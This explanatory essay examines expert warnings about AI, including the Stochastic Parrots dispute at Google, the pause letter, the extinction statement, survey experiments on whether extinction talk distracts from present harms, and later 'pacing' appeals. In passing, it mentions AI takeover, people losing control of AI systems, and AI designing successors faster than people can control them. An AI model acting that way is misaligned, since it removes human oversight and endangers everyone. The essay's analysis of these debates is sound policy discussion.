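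## Expert testimony on present harms and human extinction

In her March 2023 article, Ghaffary relied on what scientists and executives believed about whether AI will one day wipe out humanity, which nobody can find out by testing a chatbot. She introduced their fear as going "10 steps further" than scams and manipulation. The article also reported on researchers who worried about harm from systems that companies had already built.

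### Google's ethics team

The team's leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, accused Google of censoring their critique, the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Its other listed authors were Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Angelina McMillan-Major, a doctoral student there. The four argued that a language model strings likely words together without understanding them, as a parrot might, and that readers mistake the fluent result for thought. Models also absorb the prejudices of the internet text they learn from, and there is too much of that text for anyone to check properly.

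*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes a video meeting in late November 2020 at which Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her name from it. Gebru left within days, and Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, told staff that the paper was not good enough and that its authors had not followed the approval process. Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. Ghaffary attributed the claim of censorship to the two women but left out Google's reply.

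Many AI researchers found little in the paper controversial, and the dispute probably made it much better known. Anyone with access to a model can test what it writes, so readers can judge the paper's claims about bias without deciding who was right about the departures.

### Altman's and Hawking's warnings

On extinction, Ghaffary quoted OpenAI head Sam Altman, who had said at a tech event that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". She then quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The Hawking interview took place in December 2014, not in 2018 as Ghaffary wrote.

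The correction matters because Google's researchers did not publish the transformer, the technology behind ChatGPT, until 2017, so Hawking could not have had it in mind. He was talking about a future machine that could redesign itself faster than humans evolve. Unlike Altman, who had inside knowledge and a company to promote, Hawking was not an AI researcher and had no AI product to sell.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not the Mitchell whom Google dismissed) told Ghaffary that the field had no agreed criteria for full intelligence, which is a reason to be careful with such predictions. If researchers can't agree on what AGI is, they can't measure how close it is, and a warning about it is hard to prove wrong. The warning might still be true, because a system that is very good at biology or at breaking into computers could be dangerous whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

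### What the makers' worry is worth

Ghaffary concluded that killer robots might be far off, but that the makers' worry about "misuse" was another reason to take it seriously. "Misuse" is an odd word after a passage on extinction because it suggests a person with bad intentions, such as a scammer with a cloned voice. People could also lose control of an AI system that nobody meant to misuse, and a developer who worries about scams isn't necessarily worried about extinction.

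Her inference is reasonable up to a point. Developers see new models before the public does, and companies don't usually warn that their product might kill everyone. But developers are experts in building models and studying how they behave now. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so developers can't calculate its probability the way engineers calculate how often an aircraft part fails. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent. The survey shows that the worry extended well beyond chief executives, but the 5 percent figure is a median of educated guesses.

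The makers could also benefit from these warnings. An executive who warns that a product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful it is. If governments respond by requiring licences, a large company can meet the requirements more easily than a start-up. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed testing before release and independent audits as well as licences, according to Axios' *AI leaders* (2023). Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, found it "such an irony" that people voiced concern about harms while rapidly releasing the systems commercially.

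Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing about beating China in AI. This time he stressed that ill-considered regulations should not slow America's efforts, Fortune (2025) reported. He did not necessarily contradict himself, since someone can support regulation and still worry about bad rules, but the new emphasis suited a company trying to grow as fast as possible.

But self-interest can't be the whole explanation. Ghaffary noted that OpenAI began as a non-profit largely out of fear of AGI. Its founders started it in 2015, years before they had a chatbot to advertise. Scientists with no AI company to promote shared that fear, and some of them signed the public warnings that followed her article.

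### The pause letter

Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement is the subject of any known article by Ghaffary.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls for a six-month public pause that outsiders can verify and that includes all the key laboratories. Governments would impose the pause if the companies could not arrange one quickly. During it, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside specialists to audit. Other AI research could continue. The Institute dates the letter to 22 March 2023, a week before Perrigo (2023) reported on it for TIME in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*.

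The letter raised fears about both the present and the future, asking whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take over even fulfilling jobs, and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humans. It also proposed new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks on AI-made material and legal liability for harm.

The institute's site lists 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the institute then began checking each new name.

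Not everyone who really signed the letter feared extinction or expected a pause. Two researchers used interviews and questionnaires to study 37 expert signatories, and found that many neither expected nor advocated a pause and that existential risk was not their main worry. All of them thought companies were releasing powerful systems too fast. They hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, push regulators to act and get the public's attention. Their concerns included convincing falsehoods, people's attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of a few companies, and some raised the working conditions of the people who label training data. AI-ethics critics share most of these concerns. The study is too small to show what share of all signatories held these views, but it does show that the letter's supporters did not all think alike.

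No major laboratory announced that it would comply with the letter's call for a pause. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was reluctant. Even Musk said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to it, according to *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023). Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, had not expected companies to stop either, and told The Guardian (2023) that they had kept going because they were in a "race to the bottom". By then, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), the letter had helped to make it normal to express deep fears about AI.

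### The reply from AI-ethics critics

The sharpest criticism came from Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who published a reply on 31 March. The letter's first footnote lists their Stochastic Parrots paper among the evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks.

They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and noted that they had made some, including watermarks, in 2021. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas and steered the discussion towards imagined digital minds, in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes harm in its summary to "the acts of people and corporations". The four wanted regulators to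 focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

This was partly an argument about responsibility. If people think of AI as a mind that might escape, they may forget that a company chose its training data, hired the workers who labelled it and decided to sell the result. The authors also objected to the institute's longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is one of the most important moral goals. Axbom's *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) quotes their description of a longtermist future with space colonies and "trillions of digital people". Someone who counts trillions of future people may give very little weight to the problems of people alive now, although people can also fear extinction just because it would kill everyone alive.

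Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She thought the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. PC Gamer reported that the institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million. Musk had co-founded OpenAI before leaving on poor terms. Mitchell also said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", a limit that laboratories can't follow unless it is defined.

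The four authors' dismissal of human-competitive AI has held up less well. Companies now pay for coding agents to do work that programmers used to do, so the term fairly describes some current systems. The authors' point about responsibility still holds, since companies decide where to use these agents and what to let them do.

### The extinction statement

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction "a global priority" but proposed no measures. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message", in a remark reprinted by the Columbia Journalism Review. The signatories did not necessarily agree on what the danger would look like or how to prevent it.

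More than 350 people had signed the statement when Roose (2023) reported on it in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. The statement was probably easier for them to sign because it made no specific demands, so they could call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority and still continue training new models.

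The strongest evidence that the statement was more than marketing is who else signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Bengio, who worked at a university, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month. They were the two most cited computer scientists. Marian Croak also signed; Google had put her in charge of responsible AI during the shake-up of its ethics team.

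No leaders from Meta signed the statement. Their absence is weak evidence against the danger, because Meta had as much interest in playing down the risk of powerful models as OpenAI might have had in playing it up. Scientists outside Meta also disagreed with the statement. In *Existential Risk?*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also invests in AI companies, wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose a meaningful risk of extinction. Experts with similar training had reached opposite conclusions, so readers could not settle the question by trusting experts in general.

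Critics responded by pointing to harms that were already happening. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* mentions exploited workers, stolen data and the resources AI consumes. Hendrycks had tried to answer this objection in the press release. He named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks, and argued that societies can manage several risks at once and that governments should confront the threat to human existence alongside these.

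### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hendrycks is right that societies can worry about more than one thing, but attention and money are limited. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay responding to the statement, warned that focusing on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, researchers and the public from mass surveillance and disinformation. Nature's editors took the same side in June 2023, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

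In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price disagreed with *Nature*, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Travelers can ignore a 1 percent chance that their train will be late, but a 1 percent chance that a plane will crash is a reason to ground it. This is a reply to people who dismiss extinction because it is unlikely, but it doesn't settle how a government should divide a budget between an uncertain catastrophe and a harm that is already occurring.

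*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the faster development then caused the fear. The timing fits, because Microsoft invested its $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, before either document appeared. According to the paper, though, executives could still distract from current harms by resisting regulation and promising to regulate themselves.

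Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

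The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with those who read none:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
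|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for multiple testing. The fall of 0.42 points is the only result that suggests distraction. After the correction it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

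This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of such coverage, because participants read the headlines once and answered soon afterwards. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas a legislator with one free hour or a foundation with one grant has to choose between them.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. The survey results are evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms, but they don't show whether the warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less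 visible. To test for an effect on institutions, researchers would have to compare what governments and funders did before and after extinction became a mainstream concern, and separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT.

The two sides' proposals were closer than their quarrel suggests. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, jointly called for three American policies to address both present and future harms. A mandatory independent audit of a company's model can cover both bias and biological weapons.

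### From a pause to "pacing"

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, went further than the pause letter by calling for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities. The letter had asked for a pause of at least six months, while the ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The statement has 134,015 signatories, more than four times as many as the letter.

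In July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published a more cautious appeal. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools that would let the world "pace" development, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately, Fortune (2026) reported. They particularly feared that AI systems would begin designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. Tegmark's "race to the bottom" helps explain the request, because no company wants to slow down unless it can verify that its rivals are doing the same.

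Like Altman in 2023, these employees had both knowledge of AI and a stake in it. But their appeal is harder to explain as advertising, since they worked for rival companies and were asking for tools that could one day restrain their own employers. Their request also required little sacrifice from them in the short term. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Fortune that "they don't want a pause".
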